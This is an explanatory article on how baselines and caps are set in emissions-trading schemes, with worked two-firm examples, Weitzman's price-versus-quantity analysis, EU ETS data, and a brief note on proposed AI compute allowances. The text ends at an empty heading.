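# Setting baselines and caps in tradable allowance schemes, for emissions and for AI compute

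## How allowance trading works and where the baseline and the cap enter

A tradable allowance scheme limits the total amount of something that a group of firms may emit or use. A regulator sets this total, called the cap, for a given period, issues that many allowances, and requires each firm to hand back one allowance for each unit it has emitted or used. Firms may trade allowances with each other. Existing schemes are commonly called cap-and-trade or emissions trading, and one allowance usually covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

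Economists worked out the idea of allowance trading in the 1960s. American regulators tried it for local air pollution from power plants in the 1970s and for lead in petrol in the 1980s. In 1990 Congress set up the first large programme with an absolute limit on emissions, which covered sulphur dioxide from power plants. The European Union opened its carbon market, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), in 2005. By 2021 such schemes operated in 38 countries, 18 states or provinces and six cities, which together accounted for more than 40 per cent of world GDP. *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021) is the source of these figures. It is a handbook for governments from the World Bank and the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments interested in carbon markets.

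A cap is usually set relative to a baseline, which is a reference quantity such as emissions in a past year or a forecast of emissions without the scheme, known as business as usual. A regulator who wants to cut emissions by 30 per cent, for example, has to decide what level to measure the cut from. Regulators also use baselines to divide the cap among firms and, in some schemes, to decide who has earned a credit. If the baseline is too high, a cap that looks strict can do very little to reduce emissions.

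A few writers have proposed allowance trading for artificial intelligence, with computing power ("compute") in place of emissions. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), perform enormous numbers of these steps in parallel. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal parameters over a large body of data, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer its users. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the training of a leading language model at close to 10^27 FLOP and an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so one such training run takes as much computation as more than a trillion queries. The paper proposes annual allowances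 for inference only. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. No compute scheme of this kind appears to be in force anywhere, so the evidence on how allowance schemes work in practice comes from pollution.

### One compliance cycle

The regulator sets the cap before the period opens, preferably years ahead so that firms, which replace boilers and furnaces on long schedules, can plan for it. It then auctions the allowances or gives them to firms for free. Auctions raise money that the government may spend, return to households or use to lower other taxes. Free allowances are allocated by a formula, typically based on a firm's past emissions (grandfathering) or its output multiplied by a standard emission rate (a benchmark). Many schemes combine auctions with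 free allocation.

Firms trade allowances throughout the period, which produces a single price per allowance. A firm that can cut a tonne of emissions for less than that price will do so, because it then has one more allowance to sell or one fewer to buy. A firm whose cuts would cost more buys allowances instead. All else equal, a lower cap means a higher price.

Meanwhile, firms measure what they emit. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* gives the European timetable. An industrial plant must get its monitoring plan officially approved before the monitoring period starts. After each calendar year, the operator writes an emissions report, has an accredited verifier check it, and submits it by 31 March. By 30 September, the operator must surrender allowances equal to the previous year's emissions, through an electronic registry that tracks every allowance from issue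 to cancellation. The operator can sell leftover allowances or keep ("bank") them for later years.

An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, which rises every year with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. The operator still owes the missing allowances after paying, according to Ireland's EPA, the environmental agency that enforces the system there. This rule does a good deal to hold emissions to the cap. If paying the penalty cancelled this obligation, no firm would pay more than the penalty to buy an allowance or cut a tonne of emissions. Once the market price reached that level, firms could emit as much as they liked above the cap for a fixed charge per tonne.

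### A market of two firms

In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each emit 100 tonnes a year. Both can cut their emissions, but each further tonne costs more to cut than the one before. The cost of cutting the next tonne, called the marginal abatement cost, is q for A and 3q for B after q tonnes of cuts, so the tenth tonne costs A about 10 and B about 30. The total cost of cutting q tonnes is q²/2 for A and 3q²/2 for B.

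The regulator wants emissions to fall by 30 per cent. It takes the firms' true emissions, 200 tonnes, as the baseline and sets a cap of 140 tonnes. Suppose first that it orders each firm to cut 30 tonnes. Firm A spends 450 and firm B spends 1,350, for a total of 1,800. B's last tonne costs 90 to cut, while A could have cut one more for about 30.

Trade removes that waste. If each firm receives 70 allowances, A will cut more than 30 and sell its spare allowances, and B will cut less and buy them, until the last tonne cut costs both the same. At that point A's cut is three times B's. The two cuts must add up to 60, so A cuts 45 and B cuts 15, and an allowance costs 45. Abatement now costs 1,012.5 at A and 337.5 at B, or 1,350 in total, which is a quarter less than under the uniform order for the same emissions of 140. A sells 15 allowances to B for 675, so A's net cost falls from 450 to 337.5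 and B's from 1,350 to 1,012.5.

Now suppose each firm would have emitted 100 tonnes but has persuaded the regulator that it would have emitted 130, perhaps by pointing to an unusually busy year or by forecasting growth that never comes. The official target is still a 30 per cent cut, but 30 per cent off a baseline of 260 tonnes gives a cap of 182. The two firms would have emitted 200 tonnes without the scheme, so they need to cut only 18 between them to meet the cap.

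| | Correct baseline (200) | Overstated baseline (260) |
|---|---|---|
| Official cut | 30% | 30% |
| Cap | 140 | 182 |
| Real cut from 200 | 60 (30%) | 18 (9%) |
| Cuts by A and by B | 45 and 15 | 13.5 and 4.5 |
| Allowance price | 45 | 13.5 |
| Total abatement cost | 1,350 | 121.5 |

More generally, if the official cut is r and the baseline is too high by a fraction e, the real cut is 1 − (1 − r)(1 + e). With r = 0.3 and e = 0.3, that gives 0.09. The real cut disappears once e reaches r/(1 − r), which is about 43 per cent for a 30 per cent target but only 11 per cent for a 10 per cent target. Beyond that threshold, firms hold more allowances than they need, and the price drops to zero unless they expect to use the spare ones later. A modest first cap, which a cautious government might choose, therefore leaves little room for error in the baseline data.

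A price of 13.5 where the regulator expected 45 could mean that the baseline was too high, or that firms found cheaper ways to cut than anyone had foreseen. The regulator cannot tell which from the price alone. It needs a new estimate of business as usual, which is the same quantity that was uncertain in the first place.

### Deriving the cap, dividing it, and awarding credits

In the example, the regulator derived the cap from the baseline, so the error in the baseline became an error in the total. Baselines also have other uses, in which the same error has other effects.

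Suppose the regulator has already fixed the cap at 140 and uses the baselines only to divide it, in proportion to each firm's figure. If both firms claim 130, each still receives 70 allowances. If only A inflates its figure, A receives about 79 and B about 61. At a price of 45 per allowance, A gains about 411, all of it at B's expense. Emissions stay at 140 in both cases.

A baseline can also determine credits. In a baseline-and-credit scheme, the regulator gives each firm a baseline instead of issuing a fixed stock of allowances. A firm that stays below its baseline earns credits, and a firm that exceeds it must buy credits from others. Suppose A and B each have a baseline of 70. If A emits 55 and B emits 85, A earns 15 credits and B buys them, so the result is the same as under the cap of 140. The World Bank and ICAP accept that the two designs can be equivalent when a cap-and-trade scheme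 gives out all its allowances for free on the basis of past emissions.

The two schemes can allow different total emissions when conditions change. Suppose a third firm, C, opens with a baseline of 70 and emissions of 60. Under baseline-and-credit, C earns 10 credits that it can sell to A or B, and the three firms may now emit a total of 210. Under cap-and-trade, C must obtain 60 of the existing 140 allowances, which leaves 80 for A and B. As Bornstein and Bedi observe, a credit programme has no upper limit on the number of credits, so total emissions can rise in a growing economy even if every firm complies.

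An overstated baseline has its most direct effect here. A firm that would have emitted 100 tonnes anyway but has a baseline of 130 receives 30 credits without changing anything. How much this matters depends on who buys the credits. A scheme that rewards reductions without requiring them needs outside buyers, often firms in a separate cap-and-trade scheme that accepts the credits in place of allowances. Those firms can then use the 30 credits to emit 30 tonnes more than their cap permits, with no reduction elsewhere to offset the increase.

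The World Bank and ICAP also regard baseline-and-credit as more complex and generally more expensive to run than cap-and-trade, because the regulator must calculate a baseline for every activity or sector and then measure each firm against it. They say cap-and-trade needs no baseline, only a decision on the level of the cap. That is correct if "baseline" means a line for awarding credits. A legislature could write "140 tonnes" into law without referring to any other figure. But governments commonly set a target as a percentage below the level in some year or forecast, and commonly give away at least some allowances by formula. Both practices require a baseline.

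### When the division of allowances makes no difference

In the two-firm market, once the cap is fixed, the way allowances are allocated does not affect how much each firm emits. If A receives all 140 allowances and B none, A still cuts 45 tonnes and B 15. Each allowance A uses to cover a tonne is one it could have sold for 45, so A cuts every tonne that costs less than 45 to cut, whether it began with 140 allowances, 70 or none. The same is true of B. The allocation does change who pays. When A starts with all the allowances, B must buy 85 from it for 3,825. If the government auctions all 140 instead, the two firms pay it 6,300 in total and make the same cuts.

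The main formal result economists have taken from Montgomery (1972), *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, is that in a competitive licence market, trade leads to the cheapest pattern of abatement however the regulator distributes the licences at the start. Kenneth Arrow had earlier shown that creating a separate market for each harm, identified by the person who causes it and the person who suffers it, could in principle bring pollution under the price system. But each of those markets would have only one buyer and one seller, so nothing would push them towards a competitive price. Licences that many firms can trade with one another avoid this problem.

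Montgomery's own findings were less sweeping. Krupnick, Oates and a co-author point out that he analysed two kinds of licence. Pollution licences give a right to add to pollution at a particular place, and they are likely to burden firms with high transaction costs because one chimney can affect many places. Emission licences are much simpler to trade, but they produce the least-cost result only if the initial allocation meets an "extremely restrictive" condition, and sometimes no allocation can meet it. The difficulty arises with pollutants such as smoke, whose harm depends on which chimney they come from. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne from A does the same harm as a tonne from B, and the simple version of the theorem fits it far better.

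Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, examined whether carbon markets and other existing schemes have the "independence property", meaning that the final outcome is cost-effective and does not vary with the initial distribution of allowances. Their interest was partly political, because where the property holds, legislators can give free allowances to win over reluctant industries or regions without changing total emissions or the cost of reducing them.

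Hahn and Stavins note that market power is one way the property can fail. The figures above assumed that both firms take the price as given, which is reasonable with hundreds of firms but doubtful with two. If each firm starts with 70 allowances, A is the only seller. If A exploits that position, it does best by selling about 8.6 allowances instead of 15. The price rises to about 64, A cuts 38.6 tonnes and B cuts 21.4, and the same total reduction costs about 1,433 instead of 1,350. If the regulator had given A 55 allowances and B 85 at the outset, neither firm would have needed to trade, and A could not have gained from market power.

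Trading costs can also make the initial allocation affect how much each firm cuts. Suppose fees and paperwork cost 12 per allowance traded. If each firm starts with 70 allowances, they stop trading when B's marginal cost is still 12 above A's, with A cutting 42 tonnes and B cutting 18. If A starts with 40 and B with 100, B becomes the seller, and the same fee leaves A cutting 48 tonnes and B cutting 12. The cap fixes the total reduction at 60 tonnes in both cases.

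The argument also holds only if a firm's behaviour cannot affect its allocation. Some regulators recalculate free allowances from a firm's recent emissions or output, a practice known as updating. If emitting a tonne this year brings a firm extra allowances next year, a firm that cuts that tonne loses those allowances on top of paying for the abatement, so it will cut less at any given allowance price. A fixed cap still limits total emissions, but the price has to rise further before firms cut enough to meet the cap.

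## How the level of an emissions cap is chosen

The two-firm example took the government's target of a 30 per cent cut as given. A government can choose such a target by weighing the harm done by a tonne of emissions against the cost of avoiding it, or by fixing a total for several decades and dividing it among the years. More often it takes a percentage off a past or forecast level of emissions. It can also start from the allowance price that voters and industry will accept and work out the cap that would produce it. Real caps often combine these methods, all of which depend on figures the regulator knows only roughly.

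### Equating damage and cost

In economic theory, the regulator should tighten the cap until cutting one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does. In the two-firm market, A cuts p tonnes and B cuts p/3 tonnes at an allowance price of p, so the last tonne of a total cut of Q tonnes costs ¾Q. The last tonne of a 60-tonne cut therefore costs 45, and the cap of 140 is right if a tonne does 45 of damage. If a tonne does only 30 of damage, the best cut is 40 tonnes and the best cap is 160.

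This method needs estimates of damage, cost and business-as-usual emissions. Most of the damage from carbon dioxide lies in the future, so its value in money depends on how much weight the government gives to people not yet born, as well as on climate forecasts. The regulator has to rely largely on the firms for information about costs. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, pointed out that firms have an incentive to distort this information while the planners are still deciding, and that even the engineers closest to production cannot say beforehand how to reach an untried level most cheaply.

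An overstated baseline loosens the cap. If a regulator wants to cut emissions by 60 tonnes and expects them to be 220 tonnes without a cap, it sets the cap at 160 tonnes. If they would actually have been 200 tonnes, the cap cuts them by only 40.

### Dividing a cumulative budget

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and the warming it causes depends roughly on the total emitted over time. A government can therefore fix a total for several decades and divide it into annual caps. A total of 1,400 tonnes for A and B would allow 140 tonnes a year for ten years, or a steady fall from 200 tonnes a year to zero over about 14 years.

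To derive a cap from a global carbon budget, a government first needs an estimate of how much warming each further tonne of emissions causes. It must then choose a limit on warming and how sure it wants to be of staying below it. Finally, it needs a rule for dividing the global budget among countries and each country's share among its industries. Scientific evidence is of little help in choosing this rule. Dividing the global budget by population produces very different national budgets from dividing it by current emissions, and each country can make a reasonable argument for the rule that favours it.

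Delay is the other weakness. If A and B emit 200 tonnes a year for the first five years, they have 400 tonnes left, which lasts less than three years at 140 tonnes a year. A target for a single year cannot prevent this, because emissions can fall early or late and still reach the same level in 2030, with very different totals. *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition* (2024), a page from DEHSt, the German authority that runs emissions trading, makes this case for lowering the EU cap early.

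A cumulative budget also affects the rules on banking, or saving allowances for later use. If a tonne does about the same harm whether a firm emits it this year or next, there is little reason to prevent banking. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a theoretical paper, therefore favours banking for pollutants that accumulate.

### Cutting from a past or forecast level

Negotiators can agree on a percentage cut without agreeing on the cost of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, which helps to explain why this method is so common. The EU now aims to bring emissions in its carbon market 62 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. A 2023 reform raised the target from 43 per cent, according to the European Parliament. The new target followed from an EU goal of cutting net emissions across the whole economy by 55 per cent from their 1990 level.

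The method requires emissions data for the sources the cap will cover. An unrepresentative year or forecast, or a change in the scheme's scope, can leave the cap at the wrong level. When the EU brought aviation into its market in 2012, it set a separate cap of 221 million tonnes, or 95 per cent of emissions in 2004–2006, according to ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. A year later the EU temporarily exempted flights to and from most countries outside the market and reduced the aviation allowances in circulation to 38 million a year. The original cap would have been far too loose for the remaining flights.

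A cap can be several steps removed from the emissions data, as in the second EU carbon market, which covers fuel used in buildings, road transport and small industry. The European Commission (2024) started from an estimate of average emissions in 2016–2018, lowered it in a straight line to 2024, and then applied an annual reduction factor of 5.1 per cent. This gave a cap of 1,036,288,784 allowances for 2027. The plan was to base the 2028 cap on the average emissions that regulated companies reported for 2024–2026. The market's opening has since been delayed to 2028.

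### Working back from an acceptable price

Suppose ministers in the two-firm economy believe that industry can afford a price of 30 per tonne. At that price, firm A cuts 30 tonnes and firm B cuts 10, so the regulator subtracts 40 from the 200 tonnes of emissions it expects without the scheme and sets the cap at 160.

The regulator again needs the cost curve and business as usual, and the price is very sensitive to errors in either. Suppose the regulator expects firms to emit 200 tonnes without a cap, and sets a cap of 160 to produce a price of 30. If they would have emitted only 180 tonnes, the cap requires a cut of 20 and the price is 15. If they would have emitted 220, the price is 45. A 10 per cent error in business as usual therefore changes the price by 50 per cent. The method also takes account of damage only to the extent that ministers considered it when they chose the price.

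### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

A government that cares mainly about the price could tax emissions at 30 per tonne and accept whatever cut follows. Weitzman asked when a regulator does better by fixing a price and when by fixing a quantity. If the regulator has complete knowledge, the choice makes no difference, since a tax of 45 and a cap of 140 lead to the same cuts. The right price is also no easier to find than the right quantity, because both require the same information. The choice matters when costs differ from the regulator's estimate and the regulator cannot revise its decision at once. Firms then cut more or less than planned under a tax, while under a cap they cut the planned amount at an unplanned cost.

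Weitzman's formula treats the controlled quantity as a good, so for pollution it refers to clean air, or tonnes of abatement. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where

- Δ is the expected net benefit (benefit minus cost) under the best price, minus the expected net benefit under the best fixed quantity;
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, meaning the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of what one more unit of abatement costs;
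- C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, which is positive because each further unit costs more than the last;
- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, which is negative because each further unit is worth less than the last.

The formula follows if both marginal curves are straight lines near the planned quantity. Suppose marginal cost turns out higher than expected by an amount a. Under a price, firms reduce their abatement by a/C″ units, until marginal cost equals the price again. Those units would have cost an average of a/2 more than the price. Their value would also have exceeded the price, by an average of −B″a/(2C″), because marginal benefit rises as abatement falls. Multiplying the difference between these averages by a/C″ gives the net gain from giving up the units, a²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²). The same expression holds when cost is lower than expected, and averaging over all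 possible errors replaces a² with σ².

With σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, a typical error in marginal cost is 2. The table shows a case in which marginal cost is 2 higher than expected.

| | B″ = −1 | B″ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reduction in abatement, once the cost is known | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reduction under a price | 1 | 1 |
| Reduction under a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a price, compared with the best | 0.17 | 1.33 |
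| Loss under a cap, compared with the best | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Advantage of the price (Δ) | +0.5 | −1 |

When costs differ from what the regulator expected, neither a price nor a cap produces exactly the right quantity. The price comes closer if the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and the cap comes closer if it is steeper. Weitzman gave the example of a river in which a little more pollution would make swimming unsafe. Benefits change sharply around that point, and a regulator who sets a price risks letting pollution pass it. A nearly flat marginal cost curve also favours a cap, because a small mistake in the price produces a large mistake in the quantity. For instance, with C″ = 0.5 and B″ = −1, Δ is −4.

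Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the formula's comparison of a price with a fixed quantity unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. If high costs tend to coincide with high benefits, the case for a fixed quantity is stronger, because a price would lead firms to abate less when abatement is most valuable.

One year's carbon dioxide emissions add only a little to the stock already in the air, so each extra tonne cut that year brings about the same benefit, however much has already been cut. This favours setting a price rather than a cap. The argument is weaker for a cap that fixes emissions for decades, and weaker still if warming has thresholds beyond which damage climbs steeply. Weitzman suspected that planners who were unsure how steeply marginal costs and benefits change would often prefer to set quantities, because a badly chosen price can lead to much worse mistakes.

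He also found that when many firms with independent costs produce the same thing, prices gain an advantage over separate quotas that firms cannot trade, because a single price shifts the work to whichever firms turn out to have the lowest costs. Allowance trading shifts the work in the same way, so the choice between a price and a cap with trading again depends on the slopes for the market as a whole.

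### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator can combine price and quantity controls, for example by setting a cap with a floor and a ceiling on the allowance price. Weitzman compared pure prices with pure quantities because they are simple and familiar, but he conceded that there was no good reason in principle to exclude hybrids such as a two-tier price.

The government creates a price floor by setting a minimum price at its auctions and holding back any allowances that fail to reach it, as the north-eastern American states do in their scheme for power plants. It creates a ceiling by offering extra allowances at a fixed price. While the price moves between these limits, the cap fixes total emissions. At either limit, the scheme works like a tax, fixing the price while total emissions vary.

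In the two-firm market with a cap of 140, a floor of 30 and a ceiling of 60 would work as follows.

| Business as usual | Price under the cap alone | Price with floor and ceiling | Emissions with floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 22.5 | 30 | 130 |
| 200 | 45 | 45 | 140 |
| 230 | 67.5 | 60 | 150 |

In the first row the government withholds 10 allowances, and in the last it sells 10 extra. A price floor therefore gives some protection against an overstated baseline. If business-as-usual emissions turn out lower than the regulator expected, actual emissions fall further, rather than just the price. A price ceiling protects firms if the baseline was understated, but it lets emissions exceed the cap.

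A price floor and a price ceiling both require the government to be able to change the supply of allowances. If it has given them all away for free, it has none to withhold from auction, and it can maintain the floor only by buying allowances back or charging a tax equal to the gap between the market price and the floor. A ceiling holds only while the government has extra allowances to sell, so a small reserve can slow a price rise but cannot guarantee a maximum price.

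### A cap that falls every year

Governments usually want emissions to keep falling, so they also need a rule for lowering the cap. The EU uses a straight line:

next year's cap = this year's cap − (reduction factor × fixed reference quantity)

The reference quantity is essentially the average number of allowances member states issued each year for 2008–2012. Better Regulation's *Article 9 Union-wide quantity of allowances* (2023), a copy of the relevant article of EU law, gives a reduction factor of 1.74 per cent from 2013, 2.2 per cent from 2021, 4.3 per cent from 2024 and 4.4 per cent from 2028.

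The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2023/1575* (2023) shows how the 2024 cap was calculated from the 2023 cap of 1,485.6 million allowances. The law required a one-off reduction of 90 million and an increase of 78.4 million to cover shipping, which was joining the scheme. The reduction factor of 4.3 per cent took off another 87.9 million, leaving a 2024 cap of 1,386.1 million.

The factor of 4.3 per cent applied to a reference quantity of about 2,045 million allowances, well above the current cap. The cap therefore fell by about 6 per cent of its level after the two one-off changes. That percentage grows each year because the same number of allowances is subtracted from a smaller cap each time.

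A constant percentage fall behaves quite differently. Take a cap of 100 and a rate of 4 per cent, with 100 as the fixed reference quantity:

| Years from the start | Straight-line decline | Constant percentage decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 10 | 60 | 66.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 44.2 |
| 25 | 0 | 36.0 |

The two caps are identical in the first year and still close after ten. But the straight-line cap reaches zero in year 25, after allowing a total of 1,200 tonnes from year 1 onwards. The constant-percentage cap has allowed about 1,535 tonnes by then and never reaches zero. Its total approaches 2,400 tonnes, twice as much. The phrase "the cap falls by 4 per cent a year" could describe either cap, so it is not enough to work out the cumulative budget.

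If the EU kept its 4.4 per cent factor after 2030, the cap would reach zero around 2040. To avoid this, the European Commission (2026) has proposed smaller factors from 2031. The starting point matters as much as the rate of decline, because if the first cap is 50 million tonnes too high, every later cap on the same line will be 50 million tonnes too high until someone corrects it.

### The EU's first phase

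The EU had very poor data when it set its first caps, for the trial phase of 2005–2007. Each government wrote a national allocation plan, subject to the Commission's approval, that set out how many allowances it would issue and to whom. The EU total was the sum of these plans, which ICAP puts at 2,096 million tonnes for 2005.

Before the scheme, nobody had reason to collect emissions data for the particular plants it would cover, which accounted for between 30 and 70 per cent of each country's emissions. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes how governments gathered the data in 2004 by asking companies for their recent emissions, largely on a voluntary basis and with little time to verify the answers. Companies knew that their allowances would depend on what they reported, so they had an incentive to report a higher figure when in doubt. However, officials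 checked the figures against other information, and companies had some reason to object to inflated claims by their competitors.

The baselines also differed between countries. Each government used an average of recent years, but the number of years ranged from two to six. Britain let plants leave out their lowest year, and the Czech Republic sometimes used 2004 data in place of the average. In eastern Europe, where industry was changing quickly and past data were poor, governments relied more on projections. The Commission made several governments cut their plans by a total of 290 million allowances over the three years.

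Firms then began trading, knowing the cap but not what total emissions would be. On Monday 24 April 2006 an allowance cost €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their 2005 emissions were 7 and 15 per cent below the allowances they had allocated, and the price fell by about 10 per cent. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia reported similar surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday the price was €13.35, 54 per cent lower than on Monday. A week earlier, a trade newsletter had run a guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

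The full data that the Commission published in May showed a surplus. According to Ellerman and Buchner, plants across 23 countries had received 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes, a difference of 81.3 million, or 3.9 per cent. Governments were also holding back about 85 million allowances a year for new plants and auctions. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) added the 2006 data in *Over-allocation or abatement?* and found that emissions were about 3 per cent below the allocation over the two years. Firms could not carry spare allowances into the next phase, so any left after the final settlement for 2007 were worthless.

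### Telling over-allocation from abatement

A surplus of allowances does not prove that the cap was too high. Firms may have spare allowances because they received more than they would ever have needed, because they cut emissions in order to sell allowances, or because they produced less than expected. Ellerman and Buchner use "over-allocation" only for the case in which a government issues more allowances than business as usual would have required.

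The test compares plants within a country. It divides a country's net surplus by the sum of its plants' surpluses. If the country has a net shortage, the test divides that by the sum of its plants' shortages and gives the result a minus sign. This net ratio runs from −1 to +1. Where a cap binds and firms trade, some plants should have shortages and others surpluses, and the ratio should be moderate. A ratio near +1 means that hardly any plant had a shortage, which is hard to explain by trade alone.

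The ratios below for the whole group, and for countries other than Lithuania and the UK, are calculated from the plant totals in the paper. The Polish allocation and emissions figures are partly extrapolated.

| | Allowances for 2005 (million) | Emissions in 2005 (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% | +1.00 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +12.8% | +0.98 |
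| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7% | +0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2% | +0.45 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6.3% | −0.31 |
| UK | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% | −0.72 |
| All 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9% | +0.31 |

There is no natural threshold for identifying over-allocation. Ellerman and Buchner tried +0.60, which cleared eleven countries, holding 71 per cent of all allowances, of over-allocation. The remaining countries held 29 per cent and needed about 24 per cent to cover their emissions. Ellerman and Buchner attribute at most the difference of 5 per cent, or about 100 million allowances, to over-allocation. This upper limit assumes that none of the difference came from abatement or unusual conditions.

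The test can miss a cap that is too high. Suppose a government gives one firm 30 more allowances than it needs and another firm 20 fewer, and neither changes its emissions. The country has 10 allowances too many, but its net ratio is only 10/30, or +0.33. This may have happened in the EU, where power stations as a group received too few allowances to cover their emissions while every major industrial sector received a surplus. Ellerman and Buchner accept that governments may have favoured industry on purpose.

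Estimating abatement required a figure for business-as-usual emissions in 2005. The companies' own baseline figures, centred on about 2002, came to 2,078 million tonnes. Since then, electricity production had grown by about 5.5 per cent and industrial production by about 4 per cent. Emissions per unit of GDP fell by only 0.8 per cent a year after 2000, compared with 2.7 per cent in the late 1990s. Applying each country's growth and emissions-intensity trend to its baseline gives 2,150 million tonnes for 2005, which suggests abatement of 144 million tonnes.

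The regional figures are a reason to doubt the initial estimate of abatement. They imply that emissions fell by 12.1 per cent in eastern Europe and 5.4 per cent in the west, although eastern firms had less experience of such markets and some could not yet trade because their national registries were late. Ellerman and Buchner thought it more likely that eastern baselines were inflated. They calculated that there would have been no abatement at all if the baselines were too high by about 5 per cent in the west and 12 per cent in the east. They considered systematic errors of that size unlikely, but had no independent measurements to check the baselines against. Their final range for abatement was 50 to 200 million tonnes, and they called a figure of about half the initial estimate reasonable but arbitrary.

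The surplus of 81 million tonnes is the sum of market-wide over-allocation (the allocation minus business-as-usual emissions) and abatement (business-as-usual emissions minus actual emissions). If abatement was 50 million tonnes, the allocation was 31 million above business as usual. If abatement was 144 million, the allocation was 62 million below business as usual, and the cap was a constraint. At 70 million, about half the initial estimate, the allocation was only 11 million, or half a per cent, above business as usual. The 2005 data are therefore not enough to show whether the cap as a whole was too high, although the allocation in a country such as Lithuania almost certainly was.

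Later estimates do not resolve the ambiguity. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used a statistical model of past industrial emissions to estimate business as usual for each country. They concluded that over-allocation and abatement had both occurred, along with under-allocation in some places and inflated emissions in others. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, put abatement over the three years at 120 to 300 million tonnes. This averages 40 to 100 million a year, compared with Ellerman and Buchner's range of 50 to 200 million. Set against the 2005 surplus, the annual figures would put the allocation between 2 per cent above business as usual and 1 per cent below it.

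## Baselines taken from past emissions

EU governments collected emissions data from companies in 2004 for grandfathering, or free allocation in proportion to past emissions. Bornstein and Bedi write the rule as

allocation = γ × H

where H is the firm's historical emissions, which serve as its baseline, and γ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. In the two-firm market with a cap of 140, γ is 0.7. An inflated H only takes allowances from other firms if the regulator has already fixed the cap, but it loosens the cap if the regulator fixes γ first and then adds up the allocations.

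### Choosing the base period

A firm's emissions rise and fall, so the regulator has to decide which years count. Suppose A emitted 120, 100 and 80 tonnes over three years while B emitted 80, 100 and 120. Together they emitted 200 tonnes every year. With γ = 0.7, four possible rules give these results:

| Rule | A's baseline | B's baseline | Cap | Real cut from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | 120 | 80 | 140 | 30% |
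| Three-year average | 100 | 100 | 140 | 30% |
| Average without the lowest year | 110 | 110 | 154 | 23% |
| Each firm's highest year | 120 | 120 | 168 | 16% |

Using a single common year gives the right total, but it gives A 50% more allowances than B only because A was busy that year. The year can also be unusual, as 2020 was for the UN's aviation offsetting scheme, which dropped it from its baseline. Averaging several years reduces both problems. If each firm may choose its own highest-emission year, the baselines add up to 240 tonnes, more than the two firms ever emitted together in one year, because their busy years did not coincide. Britain's rule letting plants leave out their lowest year also inflates baselines, but by less.

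Regulators find it hard to choose a base period that has good data and that firms cannot influence. Verified figures usually become available only once a scheme is running, and by then firms know that their emissions may count towards a later allocation.

Schemes that base allowances on past emissions need separate rules for plants that open or close. The American sulphur dioxide programme let plants keep their allowances after closing and made most new plants buy theirs. Most EU governments instead set aside free allowances for new plants, and many took them away from plants that closed. *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency* (Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats, 2005) examines how such rules affect power stations. Suppose an old coal plant loses 3 million a year, after paying for the allowances it uses, but receives 100,000 free allowances worth 45 each, or 4.5 million in total.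 If closing the plant means losing the free allowances, the owner keeps it open. If the owner can close the plant and still sell them, the owner closes it. Some countries also required plants to run for a minimum number of hours, which gives owners a reason to generate electricity at a loss.

Free allowances for new plants are harder to judge. In the theoretical model of Neuhoff and colleagues, these allowances favour carbon-intensive technology. But in a simulation of the British power sector, they brought forward the construction of new gas plants, which replaced coal and reduced emissions. Only gas was competitive at the fuel prices the simulation assumed, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

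### Rewarding firms for emitting

Suppose the regulator uses updating and announces that this year's emissions will count towards next year's allocation. A firm that emits a tonne now uses up an allowance worth p. It also earns s extra allowances next year, worth p′ each at that time. A discount factor, β, converts next year's money into today's, so the net cost of emitting the tonne is

c = p − β·s·p′

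With p = p′ = 45, s = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the extra half-allowance is worth about 21.4 today, so the net cost of emitting a tonne is about 23.6. At a price of 45, firm A would normally cut 45 tonnes and firm B 15. At the lower net cost, A cuts only 23.6 tonnes and B 7.9.

The net cost can be negative. Before a scheme opens, p is zero, so a firm that expects its current emissions to count toward its future allowances gains from every extra tonne. Neuhoff and colleagues give the example of European companies in 2004 that saw a 50% chance of receiving 0.7 allowances in 2008 for each tonne they emitted. At an expected price of €20 and a discount factor of 0.9 a year over five years, emitting one more tonne was worth €4.1 to them. Such a company would have had a reason to run its coal plants more. The paper does not measure whether companies acted on this incentive.

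A regulator can avoid rewarding firms that raise their emissions to get more allowances by choosing base years that ended before anyone expected a scheme. It must also convince firms that it will never move the base period forward, which is difficult when allocations cover only three or five years and are then renegotiated.

### Why the price rises when the total is fixed

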